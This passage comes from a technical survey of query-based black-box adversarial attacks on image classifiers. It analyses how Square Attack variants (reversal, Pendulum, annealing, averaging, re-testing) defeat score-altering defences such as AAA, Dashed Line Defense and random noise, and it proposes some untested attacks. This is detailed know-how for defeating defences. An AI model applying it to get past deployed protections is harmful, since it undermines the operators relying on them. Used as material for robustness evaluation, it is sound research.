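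That conclusion is sound for a search that keeps to one direction. An always-opposite search that starts between the trough and the peak climbs to 1.72 and stalls there, close to the label change. One that starts above the trough climbs away towards 7.72. The test did not include a search that could reach the peak and then turn round. Even if Chen and colleagues had included one, 100 queries would have allowed at most four switches with a threshold of 23, or ten with a threshold of 10.

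They also argued that adaptive attacks are impractical because the attacker doesn't know which defence is in place, has to use queries and manual effort to find out, and can be thwarted if the defender smooths the curve. This argument has some force against an attack built around one particular curve, but much less against alternation, which doesn't require the attacker to know the curve. The rule responds only to the search stalling, and the same rule works on both versions of AAA. The attacker also loses little by using it when there is no defence, since it still reduces an undefended WideResNet-50 to 5.9% accuracy.

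### Alternation with a larger budget

Fu and colleagues tested the reverse tactic with the same ImageNet images and budgets as their standard attack. Each cell in the next table gives the accuracy under the standard rule and then under the reverse tactic:

| Model | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 73.4% → 22.2% | 52.4% → 36.8% | 72.3% → 71.9% |
| RegNet-Y | 79.9% → 17.5% | 61.7% → 41.5% | 76.4% → 77.7% |
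| MaxViT-T | 91.9% → 40.6% | 70.5% → 56.3% | 91.0% → 90.9% |

AAA-sine lost between 14 and 20 points, and AAA-linear lost more than 50 on every model. Fu and colleagues ran each experiment once, so differences of about a point mean little, but these drops are far too large to be noise. The results were similar in an ℓ2 test with a budget of 10 and 1,500 queries, where the reverse tactic lowered WideResNet-50's accuracy from 87.4% to 26.9% with AAA-linear and from 70.7% to 50.6% with AAA-sine, and left it at 85.9% with DLD.

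Of the two AAA versions, AAA-linear defends better against the standard rule but worse against the reverse tactic. One likely reason is the shape of the lowest interval. Once a search on AAA-linear is below 6, a single climb takes it to the label change. On AAA-sine, a search coming down through the same interval must pass two turning points and can go in the wrong direction at either.

The fall from Chen and colleagues' 76.41% to Fu and colleagues' 36.8% cannot be attributed to alternation, because the two tests used different datasets and models. Fu and colleagues also allowed 25 times as many queries and a perturbation budget about 1.6 times as large. They used only correctly classified images, so accuracy started at 100%, compared with just under 95% in the earlier test. The fair comparison is within Fu and colleagues' table, where only the acceptance rule differs between the two figures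 in a cell.

It is unclear how much of the new attack's success depends on the larger query budget, because Fu and colleagues didn't test the fixed opposite rule at 2,500 queries and Chen and colleagues didn't test alternation at 100. More queries barely help a greedy search that is already trapped. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, accuracy with AAA-linear fell only from 81.36% after 100 queries to 80.59% after 2,500. The extra queries become useful when the attacker has a rule for escaping the trap.

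### The Pendulum results

Dashtbani and colleagues' results show how many queries alternation can take. They attacked a ResNet-18 protected by AAA-sine, with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Square Attack | 45.80% | 115 |
| Pendulum, k = 5 | 74.88% | 2,370 |
| Pendulum, k = 10 | 81.42% | 2,946 |

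With k = 10, the success rate rose by 35.6 percentage points, but the average number of queries rose about 26-fold. That average includes the easy images that the standard attack also breaks. If those images took the same number of queries as before, the additional successes took about 6,600 queries on average. An evaluator who stopped at 2,500 queries would probably have missed many of them and might have concluded that AAA-sine is fairly robust.

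The defence in this test had an interval of 4, which Dashtbani and colleagues took from the official implementation, whereas Chen and colleagues' paper gives 6. At the same amplitude, the shorter interval makes every slope a third shorter. The search then passes more turning points on the way down, but a large square can jump over them more easily. It is hard to say which effect is stronger, so the gain of 35.6 points may not hold at an interval of 6.

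Javeri and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on the Pendulum attack, tested it against AAA-sine too, again with an interval of 4 but with only 1,000 queries per image. On ViT-B/16 and ImageNet, the Pendulum attack with k = 10 raised the success rate from 26.7% to 40.5%. This gain is less than half of what Dashtbani and colleagues found. The smaller query budget could explain much of the difference, but the model and dataset also differed. Against GCD, the same attack did slightly worse than the standard one.

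### Why Dashed Line Defense resists reversal

DLD was the only one of the three maps on which the reverse tactic did not help. Choosing a direction helps an attacker only if that direction stays right over a wide enough range of true loss. On AAA-linear it stays right for up to 6 units, and on AAA-sine for 2.6 or 3.4 units, depending on the slope. On DLD with the published settings, the branch changes every 0.12 units.

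The right direction on DLD depends only on which branch the current image is on. It is up from the lower branch and down from the upper one, so a single accepted proposal can make the current direction wrong by moving the search to the other branch.

Suppose the search has just started to climb from an image with a true loss of 4. This image is on the lower branch, with an observed loss of 0.6, so climbing is correct. The search accepts a slightly better image with a true loss of 3.9, which is on the upper branch and has an observed loss of 4.53. The search should now descend, but it is still climbing, so it rejects every better image in the interval and accepts a worse one with a true loss of 4.1 and an observed loss of 4.67. After two accepted proposals, it is further from the label change than when it started.

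The stagnation count doesn't prevent this, because it counts only rejections. Accepting a worse image resets it to zero, so the search can keep accepting worse images for a long time before it switches direction. This also happens on AAA. In the first row of the AAA-linear table, the search drifted from 8 to 11.8 before it stalled. But on AAA the next phase can recover the loss with a long run of good steps. On DLD, with half of the images on each branch, a direction stays right for only about two accepted steps on average.

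Fu and colleagues varied the pattern of the branches, and the results fit this explanation. They raised the perturbation budget to 0.07 in these runs to make the differences easier to see. Wider slices made the reverse tactic much more effective, because each branch continued for longer. They also reduced the share of losses on the upper branch while keeping the slices at their usual spacing, and the reverse tactic worked only when that share was below 1.5%.

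Such a small share is enough to stop the attack because, within an interval, every image on the upper branch has a higher observed loss than any image on the lower branch. A climbing search therefore always accepts an upper-branch image when one appears. At a share of 1.5%, about one proposal in 67 would be on the upper branch, so an attack with 2,500 queries would come across dozens of them. An evaluator can use the log of true and observed losses to measure how much a typical accepted proposal changes the true loss. These runs suggest that reversal is promising if the map keeps the same slope over many steps of that size.

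### The theorem on reversals

Fu and colleagues also proved a result about the reverse tactic, their Theorem 4.2. It concerns the random version of DLD and keeps the assumptions of their theorem on greedy search, with p the chance of the upper branch and ε the limit on how far one proposal can change the true loss. The expected number of switches is then at least

$$2\left\lfloor \frac{\tau - 2\epsilon}{\epsilon} \right\rfloor p(1-p).$$

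The proof assumes an ideal generator, which never proposes a worse image, and a search that accepts every proposal. Since each step lowers the true loss by less than ε, the search must pass through at least ⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋ images before the label can change. It has to switch direction whenever two consecutive images are on different branches. Changes from upper to lower and from lower to upper each have probability p(1 − p), so the total is 2p(1 − p). Summing this over all consecutive pairs gives the bound.

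For p = 0.5, τ = 6 and ε = 0.5, the bound is five switches. With a threshold of 23, five switches require at least 115 rejected queries, less than a twentieth of Fu and colleagues' budget. If ε is 0.1, the bound rises to 29 switches, or 667 rejected queries, still well within the budget. An attacker who needed only the minimum number of switches would therefore have plenty of queries left, so the theorem can't explain why DLD kept 71.9% accuracy on WideResNet-50.

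The theorem sets a minimum number of switches for a successful search. Unlike the theorem on greedy search, it doesn't limit the probability of success. Fu and colleagues write that the attack's measured effectiveness is even lower than the bound because the proof assumes an optimal attacker, but a count of switches doesn't measure effectiveness. Assuming an ideal generator also removes the main difficulty that a real attacker faces on DLD. A real generator often proposes worse images, and a search going in the wrong direction accepts them.

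The case that DLD resists reversal therefore rests on the experiments. They cover three models and two norms, and the random version did as well as the deterministic one, with both keeping 71.9% on WideResNet-50. But all the experiments used Square Attack and a threshold of 23, and the defence's designers ran them.

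## Accepting worse candidates at a fixed rate or by annealing

A greedy search that lands on DLD's lower branch rejects every better image in the interval, so it can't escape by waiting for a better proposal. It is stuck in a false minimum, where the current image has a lower observed loss than anything within reach but the label hasn't changed. Unless a single large step leads out of the interval, the search must at some point accept a higher observed loss.

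While it is climbing, the reverse tactic accepts candidates that appear worse, but on DLD its direction soon becomes wrong. Fu and colleagues therefore also tested two rules that accept every candidate that appears better and sometimes accept one that appears worse.

### The two rules

The simpler rule accepts worse candidates at a fixed rate q:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}}(x_{\text{new}}) < \mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}}(x_k), \\ q & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

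The search accepts a worse candidate with fixed probability q, no matter how much worse it is. With q = 0 this is the greedy rule, and with q = 1 the search accepts every candidate and moves at random. Fu and colleagues used q = 0.5.

Simulated annealing takes the size into account. It replaces q with

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}}(x_{\text{new}})-\mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}}(x_k)}{T}\right),$$

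where T is the temperature. At T = 2, the search accepts a rise of 0.1 about 95% of the time and a rise of 4 about 14% of the time. A very hot search accepts almost anything, and a very cold one is practically greedy. The full procedure is:

1. Set the temperature to its starting value.
2. Generate a proposal and query the model. If the label has changed, stop with a success.
3. If the observed loss is lower than the current image's, accept the proposal. Otherwise accept it with the probability given by the formula.
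4. Cool the search by multiplying T by a number slightly below 1.
5. If the search has rejected a set number of proposals in a row, reheat it by returning T to its starting value.
6. Go back to step 2 until the query budget runs out.

Fu and colleagues started at a temperature of 25, multiplied it by 0.997 at each iteration and reheated after 20 consecutive rejections. Without step 5, a search that cooled inside a false minimum would probably stay there for the rest of its budget. The fixed-rate rule needs only steps 2, 3 and 6. Like the greedy rule, both rules use one query per proposal.

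Step 2 matters more here than in a greedy attack. A greedy search never replaces an image with one that has a higher observed loss, so an attacker could check only the final image. A search that accepts worse candidates can discard a successful image and end on an unsuccessful one, and checking only the final image would then record a failure.

The search can also miss a success if the code computes the loss as the highest score minus the second highest. Suppose the current cat image has an observed loss of 0.6, and on the next proposal "fox" leads "cat" by 0.3. With the published settings, DLD widens that lead to 2.01. The margin loss for "cat" is then −2.01, which any of these rules would accept. But the top-minus-second formula gives +2.01, which makes the proposal look much worse than the current image. Unless the search checks the label first, it may discard the proposal.

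### One escape from a Dashed Line trap

The search in the earlier example is stuck on DLD's lower branch, with a true loss of 4 and an observed loss of 0.6. The table shows one possible escape, with large steps to keep it short. The last column gives the chance that annealing at T = 2 accepts the proposal. The fixed-rate rule accepts each apparent setback with probability 0.5.

| Proposal | True loss | Branch | Observed loss | Change | Chance at T = 2 |
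|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | Upper | 4.18 | +3.58 | 17% |
| 2 | 2.9 | Upper | 3.83 | −0.35 | 100% |
| 3 | 2.3 | Lower | 1.11 | −2.72 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.9 | Lower | 1.23 | +0.12 | 94% |
| 5 | 1.3 | Upper | 2.71 | +1.48 | 48% |
| 6 | 0.7 | Lower | 1.59 | −1.12 | 100% |
| 7 | 0.2 | Lower | 1.74 | +0.15 | 93% |
| 8 | −0.2 | | Negative | | Label changed |

The greedy rule would have rejected the first proposal. The fixed-rate search accepts all eight of these proposals one time in 16, and annealing at this temperature does so about 7% of the time. The third proposal puts the search back on the lower branch, where a greedy search would be stuck again, so a search rarely escapes by accepting only one worse candidate.

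In this trace every proposal is truly better than the last. A real generator also produces many truly worse images, and the search accepts plenty of those too. Suppose that the search stays within one interval, that q = 0.5 and that each proposal is equally likely to land on either branch. The chances of acceptance are then:

| Current image | Truly better proposal | Truly worse proposal |
|---|---|---|
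| On the lower branch | 50% | 75% |
| On the upper branch | 100% | 75% |

Half of the worse proposals land on the lower branch and look better, so the search always accepts them, and it accepts half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the search spends two thirds of its time on the lower branch, because it is half as likely to leave that branch as the upper one. Overall, it accepts 67% of the better proposals and 75% of the worse ones.

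So the rule stops the search from getting stuck, but the search then moves almost at random, with a slight drift towards worse images. The drift is much stronger on AAA-linear. Within an interval, every truly worse image has a lower observed loss, so the fixed-rate search accepts all of the worse proposals and only half of the better ones.

### What the optimisation literature guarantees

Metropolis and colleagues (1953) introduced the exponential acceptance formula to simulate particles at a given temperature. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1983) replaced the particles' energy with an objective to be minimised and lowered the temperature gradually, much as slow cooling lets a metal settle into a low-energy state. Black-box attacks used annealing before anyone applied it to DLD. *Optimizing One-pixel Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses a generalised form of annealing to attack a classifier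 by altering a single pixel, instead of an evolutionary search that needed many evaluations.

The best-known guarantee comes from Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*. For a temperature that falls as

$$T(t) = \frac{c}{\log(1+t)},$$

he proved that the search converges in probability to the lowest-cost states if and only if c is at least the depth of the deepest false minimum. Roughly, the depth is the smallest rise in cost that the search must go through to reach a lower state. On AAA-linear, a search at a true loss just below 6 has an observed loss near 0 and has to climb to nearly 6 before the label changes, so the depth is about 6. On DLD, the lower branch climbs only to 1.8. The depth could be as small as that if the generator's steps can jump over the slices that belong to the upper branch.

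The theorem is of little use to an attacker with a few thousand queries. According to the National Academies' *Probability and Algorithms* (1992), each attempt to escape from a minimum of depth d succeeds with probability of order exp(−d/T(t)). If c equals d and we ignore the unknown constant factor, this is 1/(1+t), or about 1% at query 100 and 0.04% at query 2,500. The sum of these probabilities is infinite over an endless run, so the search eventually escapes, but the sum grows only logarithmically. Doubling the queries from 2,500 to 5,000 adds only about 0.7 expected escapes.

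Square Attack doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes that proposals are generated the same way throughout, but the squares shrink during the attack. Fu and colleagues also lower the temperature much faster than Hajek's condition allows, then raise it again when they reheat. The attacker doesn't know the depth either, since it depends on the image, the model and the defence. However, the attacker needs to reach a changed label only once, while the theorem is about where the search ends up. An evaluator can only find out by experiment whether annealing works within the budget.

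The fixed-rate rule has been studied as the "move-acceptance hyper-heuristic", which chooses at random at each step between accepting only improvements and accepting any move. *How the Move Acceptance Hyper-Heuristic Copes With Local Optima* (2023) reports drastic differences between two standard test problems, cliffs and jumps. After a search accepts one bad step on a cliff, the slope leads on towards the optimum, whereas on a jump the slope leads back to the false minimum all the way across the valley.

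AAA-linear's lowest interval resembles a jump, since the observed loss rises all the way to the label change. DLD is a little more like a cliff, because the slope leads in the right direction once a search steps up to the upper branch. The next accepted proposal may well return the search to the lower branch, though. If the comparison holds, accepting worse candidates at a fixed rate should work better on DLD than on AAA-linear, as the acceptance rates above also suggest.

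*Speeding Up Hyper-Heuristics With Markov-Chain Operator Selection and the Only-Worsening Acceptance Operator* (2025) describes a possible improvement in which a two-state Markov chain controls when the search switches between the two modes, so it can stay in one mode for several steps. For a jump with gap m, on a problem with n binary variables, this cuts the running time from at least the order of n^(2m−1) to at most the order of n^(m+1). Replacing "accept any move" with "accept only worse moves" cuts it to the order of n³ log n, whatever the gap. This second version is close to the reverse tactic, which also accepts only worse moves for a while, and it helps explain why reversal works so well on AAA-linear. These results give an attacker ideas to try, but ImageNet images have so many input values that running times like these don't assure success within the budget.

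### Results on defended models

Fu and colleagues tested both rules in Square Attack, with the same images and budgets as their greedy and reverse attacks. Each cell gives the accuracy under the greedy rule, then the fixed rate, then annealing:

| Model and norm | RND, noise 0.01 | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50, ℓ∞ | 46.4 / 52.8 / 56.7 | 52.4 / 55.8 / 55.9 | 73.4 / 70.8 / 61.9 | 72.3 / 64.8 / 60.9 |
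| RegNet-Y, ℓ∞ | 49.8 / 56.7 / 62.5 | 61.7 / 62.1 / 62.6 | 79.9 / 76.7 / 68.5 | 76.4 / 69.4 / 66.3 |
| MaxViT-T, ℓ∞ | 71.3 / 76.1 / 78.4 | 70.5 / 78.7 / 77.3 | 91.9 / 89.6 / 82.2 | 91.0 / 84.2 / 81.4 |
| WideResNet-50, ℓ2 | 46.8 / 59.5 / 68.0 | 70.7 / 69.3 / 67.8 | 87.4 / 81.8 / 71.5 | 85.9 / 73.2 / 70.6 |
| RegNet-Y, ℓ2 | 54.6 / 64.4 / 69.2 | 70.7 / 71.6 / 74.4 | 90.1 / 84.2 / 76.2 | 87.6 / 77.8 / 75.1 |
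| MaxViT-T, ℓ2 | 60.9 / 73.7 / 79.3 | 80.6 / 79.9 / 80.2 | 92.2 / 88.5 / 83.7 | 90.5 / 83.3 / 81.5 |

Annealing was the strongest of the four tactics against DLD in every row of results. It lowered accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points compared with the greedy rule, while the fixed rate lowered it by 7 to 13. Results were similar for the version of DLD that picks its branch at random. In the ℓ∞ test on WideResNet-50, its accuracy was 70.2% under the greedy rule, 64.8% with the fixed rate and 61.3% with annealing.

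The fixed rate helped less against AAA-linear, lowering accuracy by only 2 to 6 points. Annealing lowered it by 9 to 16 points, about as much as on DLD but much less than the reverse tactic did. An attacker who can establish that the order of the losses is reversed should use that knowledge. Accepting worse candidates at random is a fallback for when no direction stays right for long.

The similar annealing results for AAA-linear and DLD are a little surprising, because DLD's false minimum may be much shallower. The temperature probably explains the similarity. At T = 25, a search accepts a rise of 6 about 79% of the time, so even AAA-linear's deepest trap is only a small obstacle. Fu and colleagues also found that changing the width of DLD's slices, or the share of losses on the upper branch, had little effect on the annealing attack. A search that accepts most proposals makes little use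 of the scores, so the way the defence distorts them matters little.

### Why accuracy rises with input noise

Against RND at the lower noise level, both rules weakened the attack on every model and in both norms. On WideResNet-50 in the ℓ∞ test, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 52.8% with the fixed rate and to 56.7% with annealing.

Comparing the defences under annealing helps explain the opposite signs. In the same test, the greedy attack left accuracies between 46.4% and 73.4%, depending on the defence. Annealing left accuracies between 55.9% and 61.9% for all the defences, and 58.1% for the undefended model. Annealing therefore seems to make the attack perform at about the same level whatever the defence does. This helps against DLD, where the greedy search does worse than a nearly blind one, and hurts against RND, where the greedy search does better.

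A greedy search does better against RND because small input noise doesn't systematically reverse the order of the losses. A better image is still more likely than not to have the lower observed loss, so the attacker gains by following the comparison. An attacker who accepts half of the candidates that look worse ignores much of that information.

The noise also makes a greedy search accept some worse images without any change of rule. *Convergence rate of a simulated annealing algorithm with noisy observations* (2017) describes an earlier proposal to use measurement noise in this way, by accepting a move whenever its estimated cost is lower than the current one. If each reading has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the search accepts a proposal whose true loss is higher by Δ with probability

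$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. For Δ = σ, this is 24%. The formula fits RND only loosely, because RND adds its noise to the input and Square Attack keeps the current image's old reading instead of taking a new one. But it shows why a search against a random defence may already have as much randomness as it can use.

Noisier query results carry less information for the attack to discard, so accepting worse candidates should do less harm. The harm was smaller at RND's higher noise level, where accuracy on WideResNet-50 in the ℓ∞ test was 53.3% with the greedy rule, 53.1% with the fixed rate and 56.2% with annealing.

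AAA-sine falls between the two cases. The greedy comparison is right on only part of each interval, so accepting worse candidates helps the search escape the troughs but slows it down where the comparison is right. The attacker's results are slightly to clearly worse under ℓ∞, and better in some cases and worse in others under ℓ2.

### Rules that nobody seems to have tried

Two relatives of annealing are just as easy to add to Square Attack, but nobody appears to have published a test of either on a score-altering defence. In threshold accepting, the search accepts any rise in the loss smaller than a set threshold, which it lowers over time. On DLD, the gap between the two branches equals the true loss minus the lower end of the interval. At a true loss of 4, a threshold of 0.2 would therefore keep the search off the upper branch but let it take improving steps of up to about 0.67 along the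 lower one. For such small steps, the search would accept better and worse images equally often, which is a little better than with the fixed rate.

An attacker who knew DLD's formula could go further by accepting only small rises while on the lower branch. Nearly every image that passed this check would be truly better. The attacker would need another rule for crossing between intervals, but within the lowest interval this looks like a serious threat to DLD, and it would be easy to test.

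Late acceptance compares the proposal with both the current image and the one the search held a fixed number of iterations earlier, so a search that has recently come down from a high observed loss can go back up. But if the search stays stuck for more than that number of iterations, the two images are the same and the rule becomes greedy. It would need something like annealing's reheating to help against a lasting trap.

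There is also no published test of fixed-rate acceptance or annealing on GCD. Javeri and colleagues tried only averaging and the Pendulum attack, the same two adaptive attacks that Dashtbani and colleagues used. The measured angles suggest that GCD mostly slows the search, in which case accepting worse candidates would probably hurt the attacker, as it does with input noise. But Javeri and colleagues' query counts on CIFAR-10 suggest that the ℓ∞ Square Attack either succeeded almost at once or got stuck for good. It succeeded on 30.7% of images against GCD, and those successes took an average of 11 queries out of 1,000 allowed, compared with 112 on the undefended model. On ViT-B/16 with ImageNet images, successes against GCD took 257 queries on average, so the search there kept making progress. Annealing is therefore most worth trying on the CIFAR-10 model.

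## Comparing candidates when the defence answers at random

Query-based attacks assume that each answer belongs exactly to the image the attacker sent. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* identifies this assumption as the weak point that random defences exploit. Averaging several answers for each image makes comparisons between candidates more reliable, but leaves fewer queries for testing new ones.

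### Where the noise enters

The simplest random defence adds noise to the scores. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (Aithal and Li, 2021) adds independent Gaussian noise to every probability the model returns. A standard deviation of 0.01 barely reduced accuracy. *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Aithal and Li, 2022) adds noise only when the top class's probability is below a threshold, so it can use more noise without losing much accuracy. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.3, ImageNet models lost about one percentage point of accuracy.

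An attack may never trigger that second version. If "cat" and "fox" are nearly tied at 45% each, the top probability is above 0.3 and the defence returns the exact answer. The noise starts only when at least four classes share the probability. With these settings, Aithal and Li held four score-based attacks to success rates of 8% or less on ImageNet, but those attacks had to produce a particular wrong label. When any wrong label counts as success, the evaluator should log how often the noise switches on.

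RND adds its noise to the input. Its designers, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved that the chance of a comparison coming out the wrong way is at most

$$\frac{2L\nu\sqrt{d}}{|h|},$$

where L limits the slope of the loss, ν is the standard deviation of the noise, d is the number of input values and h is the true change in loss. This bound tells us little about Square Attack. The loss can't change by more than L times the length of the step, and with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, a square covering a share a of the image has a length of at most 0.1√(ad). For ν = 0.02 the bound is then at least 0.4/√a, which exceeds 1 for any square smaller than 16% of the image. Square Attack starts at 5%. Fu and colleagues also object that an upper limit on the attacker's mistakes can't show that a defence works, which would take a lower limit.

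Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add the noise to hidden features between the model's layers. Their theorem gives a quantity that rises with the chance of a wrong decision. Under the same linear approximation, the chance itself is

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{R}, \qquad R = \frac{2\sigma_h^2\,\|\nabla_h \mathcal{L}\|^2}{\sigma_u^2\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|^2},$$

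where σ_h² is the variance of the feature noise, σ_u² is the variance of the attacker's random step, and the gradients are those of the loss with respect to the features and the input. R compares the variance that the noise adds to a comparison with the variance of the true changes. When the two are equal, a quarter of the comparisons are wrong. More noise brings the share closer to one half but never above it, so this kind of noise can make a comparison useless but can't reverse it as AAA-linear does.

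With random scaling, by contrast, the noise grows with the loss. Dashtbani and colleagues multiply the loss by a factor drawn uniformly from a range such as 0.5 to 10, so the error rate of a comparison depends on the relative improvement. Comparing true losses of 2.8 and 2.3 gives the wrong answer 40% of the time, while comparing 0.6 and 0.1, an equal absolute improvement, gives the wrong answer about 5% of the time.

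An attacker may be able to remove this noise without repeating queries. The same factor multiplies every logit, so it cancels when the attacker divides one gap by another. With logits of 9.1 for cat, 6.3 for fox and 4.0 for dog, the margin between cat and fox is 55% of the gap between cat and dog, whatever the factor. This ratio is free of noise and reaches zero exactly where the label changes, though it isn't the true loss. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the scaled logits, so the attack fits their threat model, but they didn't test it. The attack would fail if the interface returned probabilities and rounded the top one to 1.

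### The chance of a wrong decision

Suppose that each observed loss equals the true loss plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. (If the defence adds independent noise with standard deviation s to each score, σ is √2 s, provided the runner-up class stays the same.) The attacker takes n readings of the current image and n of the proposal, and compares the averages. If the proposal is truly better by g, the difference between the averages has mean −g and variance

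$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The attacker wrongly rejects the proposal when that difference comes out positive, which has probability

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{g}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right).$$

By symmetry, this is also the chance of accepting a proposal that is worse by g. With n = 1, it is the formula given earlier for a greedy search with noisy readings. Keeping the error at 5% takes about 5.4(σ/g)² readings of each image, which is 6 readings if g = σ and about 540 if g = σ/10.

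Halving the improvement quadruples the number of readings needed, so an attacker may do better to take larger steps. Qin and colleagues found that NES, a gradient-estimation attack, hardly ever failed on CIFAR-10 when its steps and the defence's noise were both 0.01. In 2021, Aithal and Li analysed an attacker whose steps were so small that InceptionV3's outputs changed by an average of 0.00000005. They concluded that no realistic number of repeats would help if the noise was 0.0001 or more. That conclusion holds for tiny steps, but Square Attack's early squares change thousands of input values by up to 0.1 each.

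### What 2,500 queries buy

In the example below, σ is 0.5 and every proposal raises or lowers the true loss by 0.5. The attacker takes fresh readings of both images for each comparison. The last two columns show the number of better proposals accepted minus the number of worse ones accepted, first when half of all proposals are better and then when a tenth are.

| Readings of each image | Proposals tested | Better ones accepted | Worse ones accepted | Net steps, half better | Net steps, a tenth better |
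|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 76% | 24% | +325 | −175 |
| 5 | 250 | 94% | 5.7% | +111 | +11 |
| 10 | 125 | 99% | 1.3% | +61 | +11 |
| 25 | 50 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | +25 | +5 |
| 1, with a minimum improvement of 1.0 | 1,250 | 24% | 1.7% | +139 | +11 |

When half of the proposals are better, averaging wastes queries, because the search advances fastest with single readings. They cause many mistakes but let the attacker test many more proposals. When only a tenth are better, an attacker with the same error rate accepts more worse images than better ones, and the search goes backwards. In this model, a search without a minimum improvement advances only if its error rate is below the share of proposals that are better. Averaging is therefore most useful late in an attack, when better proposals are rare. The evaluator can calculate that share from the log of true losses.

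The last row shows a rule that needs no extra readings. The attacker accepts a proposal only if its observed loss is lower than the current image's by at least δ, here 1.0. A better proposal then passes with probability Φ((g − δ)/(√2σ)) and a worse one with probability Φ(−(g + δ)/(√2σ)). The rule rejects most good proposals and an even larger share of bad ones. In this example, it matches averaging five or ten readings when better proposals are rare and outperforms it when they are common. Real improvements vary in size, though, and a fixed minimum filters out the small ones.

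### Re-testing the current image

Under a random defence, Square Attack's stored reading of the current image's loss tends to be too low, because a proposal is more likely to be accepted when its reading happens to be low. If the attack tests 100 proposals that are all exactly as good as the current image, the lowest reading so far will be about 2.5σ below the true loss. A proposal that is truly better by σ then beats the stored reading only 7% of the time, compared with 76% if the attack measures the current image again.

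The attacker can correct this by re-testing, which means sending the current image again and replacing the stored reading with the new one, even if it is higher. Re-testing before every comparison doubles the number of queries per proposal, but re-testing after every 20 rejections uses only about 5% of the queries. Re-testing matters more when the attack requires a minimum improvement, because a proposal must then beat the lucky reading by a further δ.

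In Dashtbani and colleagues' tests with factors between 0.5 and 1,000, Square Attack succeeded on 44.5% of the images within 1,000 queries, and on no more within 2,000 or 5,000. The searches seem to have stalled because, once the attack has stored a reading that the defence scaled by a very small factor, nearly every later reading will be higher, however good the image. Dashtbani and colleagues instead take the small gains from larger budgets as a sign of genuine robustness. Re-testing the current image during the attack would show which explanation is right, but their adaptive tests against random defences, like those of Qin and colleagues and of Nguyen and colleagues, used only averaging.

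### Published tests of averaging

These papers call averaging "expectation over transformation", or EOT. Dashtbani and colleagues added it to Square Attack against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and allowed 1,000 proposals regardless of how many answers the attacker averaged for each. Runs that averaged ten answers could therefore use ten times as many queries as runs with one. The last column below comes from a separate test without averaging, which allows a rough comparison at an equal number of queries. All figures are attack success rates.

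| Defence | 1 answer, 1,000 queries | 5 answers, 5,000 queries | 10 answers, 10,000 queries | No averaging, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% | 73.6% |
| Score noise | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% | 67.1% |
| Feature noise | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% | 69.0% |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
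| Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% | 46.2% |

Averaging ten answers appears to have helped the attacker about as much as spending the same queries on new proposals. The comparison is rough because the two tests gave different results where they should match. At 1,000 queries without averaging, against scaling from 0.5 to 10, the separate test gave 51.3% and the other gave 40.5%.

Averaging more answers had opposite effects against different defences. Going from 25 answers to 100 lowered the attack's success rate against the lighter input noise from 97.0% to 83.7%, but against scaling in the range 0.5 to 10, the rate rose from 62.5% to 74.1%. If Dashtbani and colleagues' general limit of 10,000 queries applied here, using 100 answers per image left room for only about 100 proposals. That is too few against light noise, where 25 answers already gave a good estimate, but against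 scaling the more accurate comparisons apparently outweighed the loss of proposals.

Qin and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they also held the budget at 10,000 queries while increasing the number of answers. The noise was 0.02, and the table gives the share of attacks that failed:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1 answer → 10 | ImageNet, 1 answer → 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 30.1% → 12.1% | 35.3% → 17.1% |
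| SignHunter | 36.7% → 19.1% | 53.2% → 43.1% |
| NES | 48.4% → 44.3% | 76.2% → 78.1% |
| ZO-signSGD | 49.3% → 42.1% | 82.5% → 86.1% |
| ECO | 72.0% → 79.3% | 66.6% → 69.2% |

Averaging clearly helped Square Attack enough to justify the extra queries. It hurt the two gradient-estimation attacks, NES and ZO-signSGD, on ImageNet, probably because they already average over many random directions. Repeating a query only reduces the noise, while querying a new direction also adds information about the slope. ECO, a search-based attack, got worse with averaging on both datasets, although Qin and colleagues mention only NES and ZO-signSGD as exceptions.

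Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern with just 1,000 queries, using a ResNet-50 with input noise on CIFAR-10. Square Attack left 52.9% accuracy with one answer per image, 42.0% with five and 35.0% with ten. SignHunter did best with five answers, leaving 17.6%, compared with 21.1% with ten. NES was slightly weaker with five or ten answers than with one.

Random defences that can change the label also make successes harder to count. If noise alone flips an image's label once in 1,000 queries, an attacker who sends 2,500 queries will see at least one flip 92% of the time without improving the image. Nguyen and colleagues therefore define an adversarial example as one for which the average output favours a wrong class. To check this, the evaluator has to send each apparently successful image many more times.

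### Repeated queries against random Dashed Line Defense

Averaging is a poor choice against the random version of DLD, which picks the upper branch with probability p at each query. For an image whose true loss is r above the bottom of its interval, b, the average answer is

$$b + h\tau + (p-h)\,r.$$

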